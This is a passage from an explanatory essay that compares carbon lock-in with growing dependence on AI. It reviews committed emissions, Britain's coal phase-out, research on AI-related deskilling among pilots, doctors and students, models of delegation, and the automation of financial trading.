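World figures fit this pattern fairly well. According to the Production Gap Report, renewables made up 92% of new power capacity in 2024 and were cheaper than fossil fuels. Yet the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that coal emissions will rise by 0.6% in 2026. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet about two thirds of the growth in energy demand, but other sources still meet the rest of the growth and all the older demand. Total fossil emissions should fall by 0.4%, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this largely to the Iran conflict and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use.

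Clean power appears to have begun displacing old power plants as well. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu et al., 2026) found that power-sector emissions fell by 0.9% that year, even as total fossil emissions rose.

### Counting the emissions already committed

Researchers measure this kind of lock-in by estimating committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it to the end of its normal life. They list the world's power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers with their ages, assume a lifetime and a rate of use for each type, and add up the emissions still to come.

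A ten-year-old coal station of one gigawatt, running at 53% of its capacity, produces about 4.6 million megawatt-hours and emits about 4.2 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Its committed emissions are what it would emit over the remaining thirty years of a normal forty-year life, or about 125 million tonnes. If the owner closed it at age twenty-five instead, it would emit about 63 million tonnes over its remaining life. Committed emissions therefore measure what a station will emit if nobody intervenes, and they give little indication of how hard it would be to intervene.

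Davis, Caldeira and Matthews made the first global count in 2010 and arrived at roughly 500 billion tonnes. They concluded that the most threatening sources of emissions did not yet exist. In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019), Tong, Zhang and colleagues counted 658 billion tonnes from equipment operating in 2018. Power stations that companies had proposed or begun would add 188 billion, for a total of 846 billion. In its 2022 assessment, the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, also assumed historical lifetimes and rates of use, and it reached almost identical totals of about 660 and 850 billion tonnes.

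At the time of the 2019 count, the world could emit another 420 to 580 billion tonnes and still have a 50% to 66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Total emissions had been around 40 billion tonnes a year, so the equivalent budget in 2010 would have been between 740 and 900 billion. The equipment that existed in 2010 could have run to the end of its life within that budget, but by 2018 the existing equipment would have exceeded what remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data. But at some point in those eight years, the world passed the limit by gradually adding equipment, when governments had been discussing the danger for two decades. Nearly half of the fossil-fuel generating capacity operating in 2018 had opened after 2004.

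The remaining budget for 1.5°C has since shrunk to 150 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project, or less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Indicators of Global Climate Change's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026) uses a different method and gives 130 billion from the start of 2026. That estimate did not fall over the past year, even though the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) attributes this to a revised estimate of human-caused warming. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C, the budget is 30 billion.

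The equipment of 2018 has been running for eight more years, so the 658 billion tonnes can't be compared directly with the budget of 150 billion. If that equipment had produced all the fossil CO2 emitted since then, at about 38 billion tonnes a year, it would have used up some 306 billion tonnes. About 350 billion would remain, still more than twice the budget. The true figure is higher, because some of those emissions came from newer equipment, which will also emit more in the future.

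These totals depend heavily on how long owners run their plants. Tong and colleagues found that existing equipment would emit only about 200 billion tonnes if power stations and factories lasted twenty years and ran at 20% of capacity, but almost 1,500 billion if they lasted sixty years and ran at 80%. Changing the lifetime by five years changes the total by 70 to 100 billion tonnes. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* forecasts a lifetime for each coal-fired unit instead of assuming the usual forty years for all of them, which should better show where early closure is plausible.

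Tong and colleagues also estimated the value of the equipment. Power stations and industrial plant account for 519 billion tonnes of the committed emissions but are worth only about $5 trillion. Writing it all off would therefore destroy about $10 worth of plant for each tonne of CO2 avoided, which is less than many governments already charge for carbon. The sunk plant is a small part of the exit cost, and the larger part is building replacements and rearranging everything Unruh described, from the grid to the jobs and tax revenue that depend on the old stations.

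### What the producers knew

Fossil fuel companies could foresee that their products would warm the planet. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller told an oil industry conference in New York that burning fossil fuels would cause warming and could melt the ice caps. The historian Benjamin Franta documented the speech in 2018 from the conference's record. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the warming that Exxon's scientists projected between 1977 and 2003 with later observations, and judged 63% to 83% of the projections accurate.

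Several large producers nevertheless worked to delay limits on emissions. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a communications plan against the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding emission targets. The group defined success partly as getting average citizens to recognise "uncertainties" in climate science. Unruh explains that such efforts had an advantage because the cost of climate policy falls on a few companies that can easily coordinate, while the benefit is spread over everyone.

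Resistance by producers is only part of the explanation, because governments had their own warnings and many voters liked cheap fuel. In 1995, for example, the United States repealed the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour it had introduced to save oil. But the optimist's argument assumes that people correct harm once it is visible, and with fossil fuels, some of those best placed to see the harm early had a reason to obscure it from others.

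### How Britain stopped burning coal for power

Britain shows that a country can give up coal power. Edison's company opened a coal-fired power station at Holborn Viaduct in London in 1882, and coal still supplied 39% of the country's electricity in 2012. That share fell to 9% in four years, and the last coal station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, shut on 30 September 2024. Measuring from 2012 slightly exaggerates the decline, because coal's share had been under 30% in 2010 and rose when gas became expensive, but the decline was still very fast for a system with a forty-year lifetime.

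The stations' age made this easier. Most dated from the late 1960s and early 1970s, so by 2012 they had outlived the forty-year lifetime that Tong and colleagues assume. Their owners had to either pay for major work or close them. In 2018 the average coal station was 39.6 years old in the United States but only 11.1 in China, which accounts for 41% of the world's committed emissions. A Chinese owner who closed a station early would give up decades of low-cost operation.

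Under a 2001 European directive on air pollution, power stations that did not fit equipment to clean their exhaust could run for only 20,000 hours from the start of 2008 and had to close by the end of 2015. Several large stations closed as a result, including Kingsnorth and Didcot A. The directive dealt with acid rain and smog, and had little to do with climate change.

Carbon pricing did the most to push out the remaining stations. From 2013 Britain charged power companies a carbon tax on top of the price of European emission permits, and by 2015 the tax had reached £18 a tonne. With permits at around £5 a tonne, a coal station paid about £21 in carbon costs per megawatt-hour, while a gas station, which emits less than half as much, paid about £9. The difference of about £12 made many coal stations more expensive to run than gas stations. Marion Leroutier (2022) compared Britain with a weighted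 combination of other European countries and found that emissions from its power sector were 20% to 26% lower on average between 2013 and 2017 than they would otherwise have been. She attributed at least 80% of this reduction to the tax.

The tax worked quickly because the substitute already existed. Companies had built many gas-fired power stations in the 1990s, and these had spare capacity. Since both the coal and gas plants were already paid for, gas had to beat coal only on running cost. Wind and solar power, helped by subsidies, then took over more of the supply, and the country also used about a fifth less electricity in 2023 than in 2012. Without the spare gas capacity, the same tax would mostly have raised bills until companies could build something else.

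A legal ban came last. In 2015 the British government proposed ending coal power by 2025, and it later moved the date forward to October 2024. Coal's share of electricity was down to about 2% by 2019, so the ban ended only the little that remained. Owners also knew from the ban that an expensive overhaul would never pay. Few people were left to fight it, since Britain's last deep coal mine had closed in 2015, after decades of decline and a bitter strike in 1984–85.

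The case fits Unruh's later argument about outside forces fairly well, since the pollution rules came from the EU and the gas-fired power stations from an earlier reform of the electricity market. Britain gave up coal power but still gets much of its electricity from gas, another fossil fuel. When gas ran short after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the grid operator paid some coal stations to stay on standby through the winter of 2022–23 as backup for the gas plants that had replaced coal.

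Closing Ratcliffe could not remove the CO2 it had already emitted. CO2 warms the planet for centuries, and its concentration in the air is now 54% above the pre-industrial level. By 2025, human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C, and the sea had risen by 23 centimetres since 1901, according to Indicators of Global Climate Change. New trees take up some carbon, but the Global Carbon Project calculates that all newer removal methods together offset less than thirty minutes of a year's fossil emissions. A society can therefore reverse an arrangement completely and still live with most of its effects.

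### Chips, power contracts and the work around them

AI also needs a lot of physical infrastructure. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, and Google's parent company Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, much of it on data centres. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey forecast that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, with AI accounting for around 70% of the total. The paper recommends that governments treat AI as planetary-scale infrastructure.

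But most of the money goes into short-lived equipment. In 2025 Amazon cut the working life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI, while Meta assumed five and a half. These are accounting estimates, and a chip may run longer if someone is willing to pay for its electricity. Still, power stations last much longer. If an owner whose machines were evenly spread in age stopped buying new ones, half would be gone in two and a half years if each lasted five years, and in twenty years if each lasted forty.

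By the same arithmetic, chip owners regularly get a chance to reconsider, because they have to replace their chips every five or six years, while a coal company makes its big decision once in a generation. The money already spent on chips therefore does little to lock in AI use. It could keep AI cheap for a while after a crash, since a buyer of bankrupt data centres would run the chips as long as the revenue covered the power bills, but the effect would fade unless somebody paid for replacements.

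Power supply lasts longer than chips. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years, or about four generations of chips, from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that the owner is restarting for the purpose. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) reports that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It describes utilities postponing the closure of coal and gas stations, reopening others and building new gas stations to serve them.

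Gui and Dai also model a government that invests in renewable power and a developer that decides how capable to make its AI. If the AI's market value grows at least as fast as its energy use as it becomes more capable, extra renewable power can lead to more AI while fossil fuel plants keep running. Under other assumptions, renewables end up powering all of the AI. These results are theoretical, though Gui and Dai calibrate the model to real electricity markets.

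These power stations could deepen carbon lock-in, but they do much less to lock in AI. A gas station built for a data centre can sell its electricity to households if the data centre closes. The owner would lose money if prices fell, but that loss would not force anyone to keep delegating decisions to AI.

Debt creates more direct pressure. When Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing for a data centre in Louisiana in 2025, it took four-year leases with options to extend, and guaranteed part of the site's value to the investors for the first sixteen years of operation. Meta can leave early but may have to pay to do so, and the guarantee will last several times longer than the first chips. Lenders who depend on such payments have a reason to want AI use to keep growing. But courts can restructure debt, and lenders can write it off. A wave of defaults could seriously damage the economy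 and still leave customers free to stop using AI.

Cars show better than coal stations how people can stay dependent on machines that are themselves short-lived. Tong and colleagues assume that a car lasts fifteen years, which is partly why transport makes up only 10% of committed emissions. Although this short lifespan should make cars easier to give up than most machines, people have replaced the whole fleet with more cars several times, because roads, suburbs, jobs and shops are arranged on the assumption that everyone can drive. Committed emissions cover only existing machines, so they don't reflect most of the reasons people keep buying new ones.

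If AI follows the same course, the lasting investment will be in the work that organisations redesign around it. The benefits office would probably own no AI chips. Its supplier could replace all its chips, or go bankrupt and sell them, without bringing back any caseworkers. The office's own sunk investments are the rewritten forms, the three-day deadline and the fifty-two posts it no longer fills, none of which comes up for renewal every five years.

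## Lost skills: pilots, doctors, students and programmers

The benefits office would find experienced caseworkers hardest to replace, and its staff can become deskilled in two ways. A caseworker who decided claims for twenty years gets rusty after watching software do it for five, while a colleague hired after the software took over never had the skill.

### Pilots and the autopilot

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), described both problems in industrial plants where computers ran the process and people stood by to take over. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that are too hard to automate. One of these is taking control when the automatic system fails. By then something has usually gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

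Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for a long time may have become a beginner again. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing above and below the target. Operators who only monitor also forget what they know, because people most easily recall what they use often. They cannot make up for this by watching closely, since even highly motivated people cannot keep watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

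Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of operators who had run the process by hand. Later operators would not have that experience. Evidence from the early years of any automation, including AI, can therefore make a system look easier to withdraw than it will be once the people who did the work by hand retire.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in. That spending would probably be hard to get approved, because the training looks most wasteful for those systems.

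Airlines have decades of experience with this problem. RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports in *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) that pilots at three large airlines fly by hand for less than five minutes of a flight on average. The group also credits new cockpit technology with reducing fatal accidents, so the aim is to keep both the automation and the skill.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested sixteen working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls. The group still flew fairly well without either. On the arrival route they missed 7 of 48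 speed targets, compared with 4 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer, which tracks the plane's position and guides it along its route, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacon. All sixteen had trained with beacons, but none still practised with them. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three went below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

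The researchers also switched off the warnings for failed instruments and introduced faults. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but they had more trouble working out what it was. The five who did not check a faulty altimeter against the others in the cockpit all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, fifteen of the sixteen pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. A similar fault occurred in 2009, when an Air France jet's speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane, which crashed into the Atlantic.

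Casner and colleagues tested a small group of volunteers once and had no scores from earlier in their careers, so there is no way to measure how much skill the pilots had lost. They had probably lost some, since they had all trained thoroughly in beacon navigation. The pattern of results matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures got significantly worse. However, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown landing approach and concluded that automation erodes fine control as well.

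In November 2013, before Casner's study appeared, American regulators issued a rule, *Pilots: Extended Envelope Training* (eCFR), that requires airline pilots to practise in a simulator every 24 months. They must recover from a full stall and fly by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and during an instrument departure and arrival. Most of this is aircraft handling, which Casner and colleagues found pilots had retained better than navigation and fault-finding.

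The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has only recommended, not required, that pilots practice flying by hand on ordinary flights. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), which lists the NASA study among its related guidance, encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, when the captain judges it safe. It advises airlines against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". An earlier FAA alert warned that some pilots can get too little practice on long flights with relief crews.

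### Doctors, students and programmers

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) is the best-known study of AI and lost skill. It covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to flag possible adenomas, a type of precancerous growth in the bowel, during colonoscopies. It counts only examinations done without the software. In the three months before the software was introduced, nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 examinations.

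The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Detection fell at every centre, though The Hospitalist reports that the size of the fall varied greatly. However, the study did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that a different mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain the change. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians' unaided performance declines after they use AI.

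Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that continuous use of such tools can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without them (reported in Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). That would mainly be a lapse of attention, and it might pass within weeks if a hospital removed the software for good. It would still matter to the patients examined in those weeks, but it would be a much smaller obstacle to giving up the software than a real loss of skill.

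Other colonoscopy research is more encouraging. A commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared trainees who had learned with AI to trainees who had learned conventionally. It concluded that AI improved the quality of the first group's later work, but it compared only six doctors.

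Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, assigned nearly 1,000 secondary school students to practise mathematics with a chatbot that would supply answers, with a guided tutor that gave hints, or without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, summarises the results:

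| | Score in practice, against no AI | Later exam without AI, against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Both tools would have looked very successful to a school that checked only the practice scores. The guided tutor avoided the harm, but students who used it did not end up measurably better at mathematics than those who used no AI. The experiment covered a few sessions with a model that is now several generations old, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

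In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, ran a similar trial with 52 software engineers. All of them could search the web and read instructions while they did a basic coding task, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (Lenharo). The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) reports that participants who stayed mentally engaged while using AI learned more than those who handed over the task, but less than the group without AI.

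These two trials measured how much people learned, not whether anyone lost a skill they already had. A quiz right after one task also cannot show whether an engineer would catch up in the following month.

People can also learn from AI on the job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents whose software suggested replies during live chats. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and newer agents gained the most. When the software went down, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement. Tsipursky suggests they learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next one, whereas a student who copies an answer skips the practice. No experiment has tested that explanation directly.

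Longer studies are rarer. Caosun and Aral cite Barcaui (2025), who found that students who studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than those who studied without it. They also cite Ehsan and colleagues (2026), who followed cancer specialists for a year and described a gradual dulling of expert judgement as "intuition rust". The case closest to the benefits office involved ordinary software rather than AI. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila described accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

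Someone who wants to reverse a delegation needs to know how quickly a skill comes back with practice. Neither Budzyń and colleagues nor the trials with students and programmers measured this. A six-point drop that disappears in a month would look the same in their data as one that takes two years of retraining to reverse.

### A model with two outcomes

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, try to work out mathematically where repeated delegation leads. Their model follows a person's skill θ, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share p of tasks that the person hands to AI. The AI has its own skill, θₐ. One equation describes how skill changes over time:

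dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

Skill grows faster the more of the work a person still does and the more they have left to learn. It declines faster the more they delegate and the more skill they have to lose. The parameter Δ sets how strongly disuse reduces skill, and the factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

The other equation describes how the habit of delegating changes:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

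Here the squared terms are the person's and the AI's errors. The person delegates more when their own errors are larger than the AI's, and less when they are smaller. The number κ sets how fast the person adjusts.

The two equations are coupled. Someone who delegates more practices less and loses skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate still more. Likewise, someone who delegates less practices more and gains skill, which makes the AI look worse by comparison, so they delegate even less. As a result, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation.

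A saddle point lies between them. It is a balance that the slightest push in the wrong direction will upset, like a ball resting on a mountain pass. It occurs where the person is exactly as good as the AI and practice offsets forgetting, which means θ = θₐ and p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). The boundary between people who will end up skilled and those who will end up dependent runs through this point.

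Suppose Δ is 2 and the AI's skill is 0.5. The saddle is then at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.33. A worker with skill 0.5 who delegates 40% of tasks has 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 pushing skill up and 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40 pushing it down. The worker's skill falls below the AI's, so the worker delegates more, and eventually everything. If the same worker had started by delegating 25%, the upward push would have been 0.375 and the downward push 0.25, and the worker would eventually have become fully skilled and stopped using the AI.

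For an AI with skill 0.9, the saddle moves to skill 0.9 and delegation of about 0.05. Even a worker as skilled as this AI becomes dependent in the long run if they start by delegating more than about one task in nineteen. The limit is even lower for less skilled workers, because the boundary never slopes down as skill rises. Huang and Vishnoi prove that improving the AI never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to dependence. As the AI approaches perfection, that set grows to include nearly every starting point.

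This outcome isn't necessarily bad for the work itself. A person who relies entirely on the better AI makes an error of only (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, so customers would hardly notice that the worker had lost their own skill. If the AI became unavailable, the error would jump to nearly 1. Relying on the weaker AI gives an error of 0.25, which people would notice. In the model, a better AI therefore reduces the error while people can use it, but makes the error rise more if they lose access.

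That interruption is the main concern of *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "AI lock-in" to mean excessive reliance that erodes people's skills and leaves society exposed when AI systems fail or are attacked. This kind of lock-in can trap people who already use the best tool available, unlike lock-in in Arthur's sense. They describe how dependence could spread from individuals to national infrastructure, and warn that a service failure or an international conflict could make the damage much worse. They argue from detailed scenarios, which illustrate the danger but don't show how likely it is.

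Huang and Vishnoi's model offers more hope of recovery. If somebody takes the AI away, p becomes 0 and any skill above zero eventually climbs back to 1. Climbing to 0.8 takes about 5 units of time from a skill of 0.4 and about 10 from 0.01. Workers in the model are stuck because they keep choosing the AI. A manager with the authority to withdraw it could get them to regain their skill, if the organisation could tolerate their mistakes in the meantime.

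Managers could also discourage delegation without banning it. Huang and Vishnoi consider adding a perceived penalty to each use of AI. A penalty of 0.24 would raise the better AI's apparent error from 0.01 to 0.25, so workers would treat it like the weaker one and could safely start out delegating more. But managers would have to make workers reluctant to use a tool that does the job better than they do.

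Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a guide to what kinds of outcome are possible and have not calibrated it to real people, so the figure of 0.33 cannot be read as a safe limit. The two outcomes depend on people freely adjusting how much they delegate. If an employer fixes the share, there is only one stable level of skill, which for Δ = 2 is 0.67 when workers delegate 20% of their tasks and 0.11 when they delegate 80%. If people learn something from reading the AI's work, as the support agents seem to have done, the dependent outcome leaves them with some skill instead of none.

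### A claimed threshold and a weekly day without AI

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make bolder claims with a similar model. They add social pressure, so that people delegate more when others do, and simulate a hundred people with some random variation. As AI capability rises from 0.85 to 0.90 on their scale, average human capability falls from 0.59 to 0.16. They conclude that human capability collapses once AI capability passes a critical threshold near 0.85. They estimate that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023 and that later models score 0.94 or more.

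The threshold is where the simulated curve is steepest, and it moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 as the assumptions change. In the underlying equations, the skilled outcome stays stable until AI capability reaches 1, but random variation in the simulation tips people into dependence earlier. The capability scale divides AI scores on tests such as medical and bar exams by those of human experts, and test scores are weak evidence of how much of a job people will hand over. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model, and that current evidence doesn't support the abrupt collapse.

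They estimate how fast skills decay in education, medicine, navigation and aviation, but they fit each field's decay rate to a single observation. A curve with one adjustable parameter can always pass through one point, so the fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape.

Park and colleagues also take a 38% failure rate among pilots to mean that the average pilot has lost 38% of their skill. That number matches the six of Casner's sixteen pilots who did not fly the published heading after breaking off a landing. If all sixteen would once have passed, six have got worse at one task, but a pass rate doesn't measure how much skill each pilot has left. The estimate also depends on which task is used. One of the sixteen failed to tune a beacon correctly, while seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing. Putting those two failure rates into Park and colleagues' formula gives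 decay rates that differ by a factor of about nine.

Park and colleagues' largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for fifteen countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits 102 scores closely with three adjustable numbers, but it measures delegation by internet access. Many other things affected schools over those two decades, including the pandemic, and ChatGPT did not come out until after the 2022 tests. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish the cause.

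They also overstate how hard recovery would be. In their supplement, they write that going from no capability to half of full capability without AI takes about 2,000 units of time, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But in their main text they report recovery times of at most 78 units, and solving their equation with the supplement's settings gives about 92. They seem to get 2,000 by assuming that people keep learning at their slow initial rate, although in the equation learning speeds up as people improve.

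Park and colleagues' most practical result concerns mandatory practice, meaning work that people must do without AI. In their simulation, with AI capability at 0.9, requiring it for 20% of tasks raises human capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people would still have less than a third of full skill. Keeping more than half requires practice on 40% of tasks, or two days in a five-day week. Park and colleagues also cite the FAA's alerts as an existing policy of mandatory practice, although the 2017 alert only recommends hand-flying and advises against unproven quotas.

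Actual pilots seem to do better than the simulated workers. Although many fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight, Casner and colleagues found their handling of the aircraft mostly intact. Their navigation was much worse. Practice on a few familiar faults may not help much with new ones, since pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The benefits office might therefore gain more from having caseworkers decide a few difficult files a week from scratch, then compare their answers with the software's, than from a whole day of routine claims. These comparisons would also give the office an independent check on the software, which might have exposed the wrongful refusals much earlier.

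Employers may not pay for this even if they understand the problem. Caosun and Aral model an employer who knows exactly how quickly AI use will erode a worker's skill. With one set of their illustrative values, and a tool of middling strength that helps novices and experts equally, the employer does best by having the worker use AI an eighth of the time. Output jumps by about 11% at first, then declines as skill fades and settles 1.6% below where it started. An employer who values early income more than later income will still choose this, because the early gains outweigh the later losses.

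A manager whose bonus depends on this year's output will go further, and part of the harm will fall on the worker, whose skill will be less valuable. In some versions of the model, experienced workers reach their full potential while less experienced ones lose their skill entirely. Caosun and Aral's results are theoretical too, but they don't depend on anyone making a mistake. Better information about skill loss, the usual remedy in the optimist's account, would not change the manager's decision.

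### People who never learned

Human skills matter most for reversing a delegation when people are the only independent check or the only fallback. Not every lost skill needs replacing. Few people regret that they can't extract a square root by hand, and a hospital whose AI fails might switch to another supplier's system instead of going back to unaided doctors. But the two systems may make the same mistakes, and someone has to be able to tell which is right when they disagree.

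In those cases, practice can keep an expert from getting rusty, and retraining can probably restore much of what an expert has lost. Neither replaces the people who never entered the occupation. Governments have sometimes rebuilt expertise after neglecting it for decades, as Britain did with trade negotiators after leaving the European Union, but rebuilding is much easier while there are still experts left to teach newcomers.

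In a hypothetical occupation of 600 people, everyone works for thirty years and ages are evenly spread, so twenty people retire every year. If employers stop recruiting, 400 people remain after ten years. Their average experience has risen from fifteen years to twenty, so the workforce may look better than before. Restoring it to 600 at that point would require one trainee for every two experts. After twenty-nine years, only twenty experts would remain, all close to retirement, and each would have to train twenty-nine people. The employers could have reversed their decision in any year, but doing so would have become much harder towards the end.

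Evidence on whether AI has begun to cut off recruitment is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a Head Topics report from November 2026. Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market explains at least part of the fall.

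Even the American figure falls far short of the recruitment freeze in the example. If employers hired 19% fewer people for thirty years, the occupation would shrink by 19% but still have experts of every age. Some firms that replaced staff with AI have already resumed hiring people. But the 19% gap could widen as AI improves, and young people may avoid an occupation they expect to disappear, which is the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

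Hiring figures also don't measure whether the people who get jobs learn to do them. A junior programmer can produce working code with AI but understand less of it, like the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, but the same systems can hurt younger colleagues, who benefit from working alongside experts. A senior engineer who used to give simple jobs to a junior and explain what was wrong with the result can now give those jobs to AI.

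AI could make up for some of this if employers chose tools that teach. Guided tutors and simulated cases might train a new caseworker faster than the old apprenticeship did, and the support agents show that novices can pick up good habits from AI while they work. But learners need time to attempt the work themselves, and somebody has to pay them while they are slow. An employer who does so risks losing them to a competitor who spent nothing on training and can afford to pay more.

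## Speed and competition: automated trading

A firm that trades shares can lose money in well under a second if its rivals are faster, whereas an employer who trains newcomers may have years before a competitor hires them away. Trading on stock and futures exchanges shifted from people to programs over about four decades, and by the end a firm could hardly make a living trading by hand. Most of these programs followed fixed rules and used no AI, so they are better evidence about competition between firms that delegate than about intelligent machines.

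### From trading floors to programs

*Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015) describes how stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, were traded at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in the mid-1990s. An investor who wanted to sell had to telephone a member firm, which passed the order by headset, hand signal or slip of paper to a broker in the trading pit, a stepped ring where hundreds of traders jostled for space. The broker shouted or signalled the order, with palms facing inwards to buy and outwards to sell. Height was such an advantage that the exchange limited the platform heels traders could wear. At the end of the 1990s, Chicago's pits directly supported about 50,000 jobs.

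The exchange approved an electronic system called Globex in 1987, but only for after-hours trading, according to a timeline from its owner, CME Group (2012). The first products were listed on Globex in 1992. In 1997 the exchange introduced the E-mini, a smaller S&P 500 contract that traded only on screen. Traders who preferred the pit could still trade the full-sized contract there.

That choice became less useful as other people left. Traders want to be where they can quickly find someone to trade with, so a market gets more useful as more people use it. This is another case of increasing returns. In 1997 the floor of the London futures exchange LIFFE still handled most trading in futures on German government bonds. By the end of 1998 nearly all of it had moved to an electronic German-Swiss exchange. The London traders still had their pit and their skills, but hardly anyone to trade with.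 The anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom recounts in *Out of the Pits* that LIFFE abandoned its floors in 2000.

American shares followed a different route, because the law had protected people who traded them by hand. If a dealer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) displayed the best price, electronic markets generally could not trade at a worse one, even though the dealer might take many seconds to respond. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted rules that ended this protection for manual quotes. The NYSE began to offer fully automated trading in October 2006. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) gives figures for NYSE-listed shares before and after the change:

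| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading volume | 79.1% | 25.1% |
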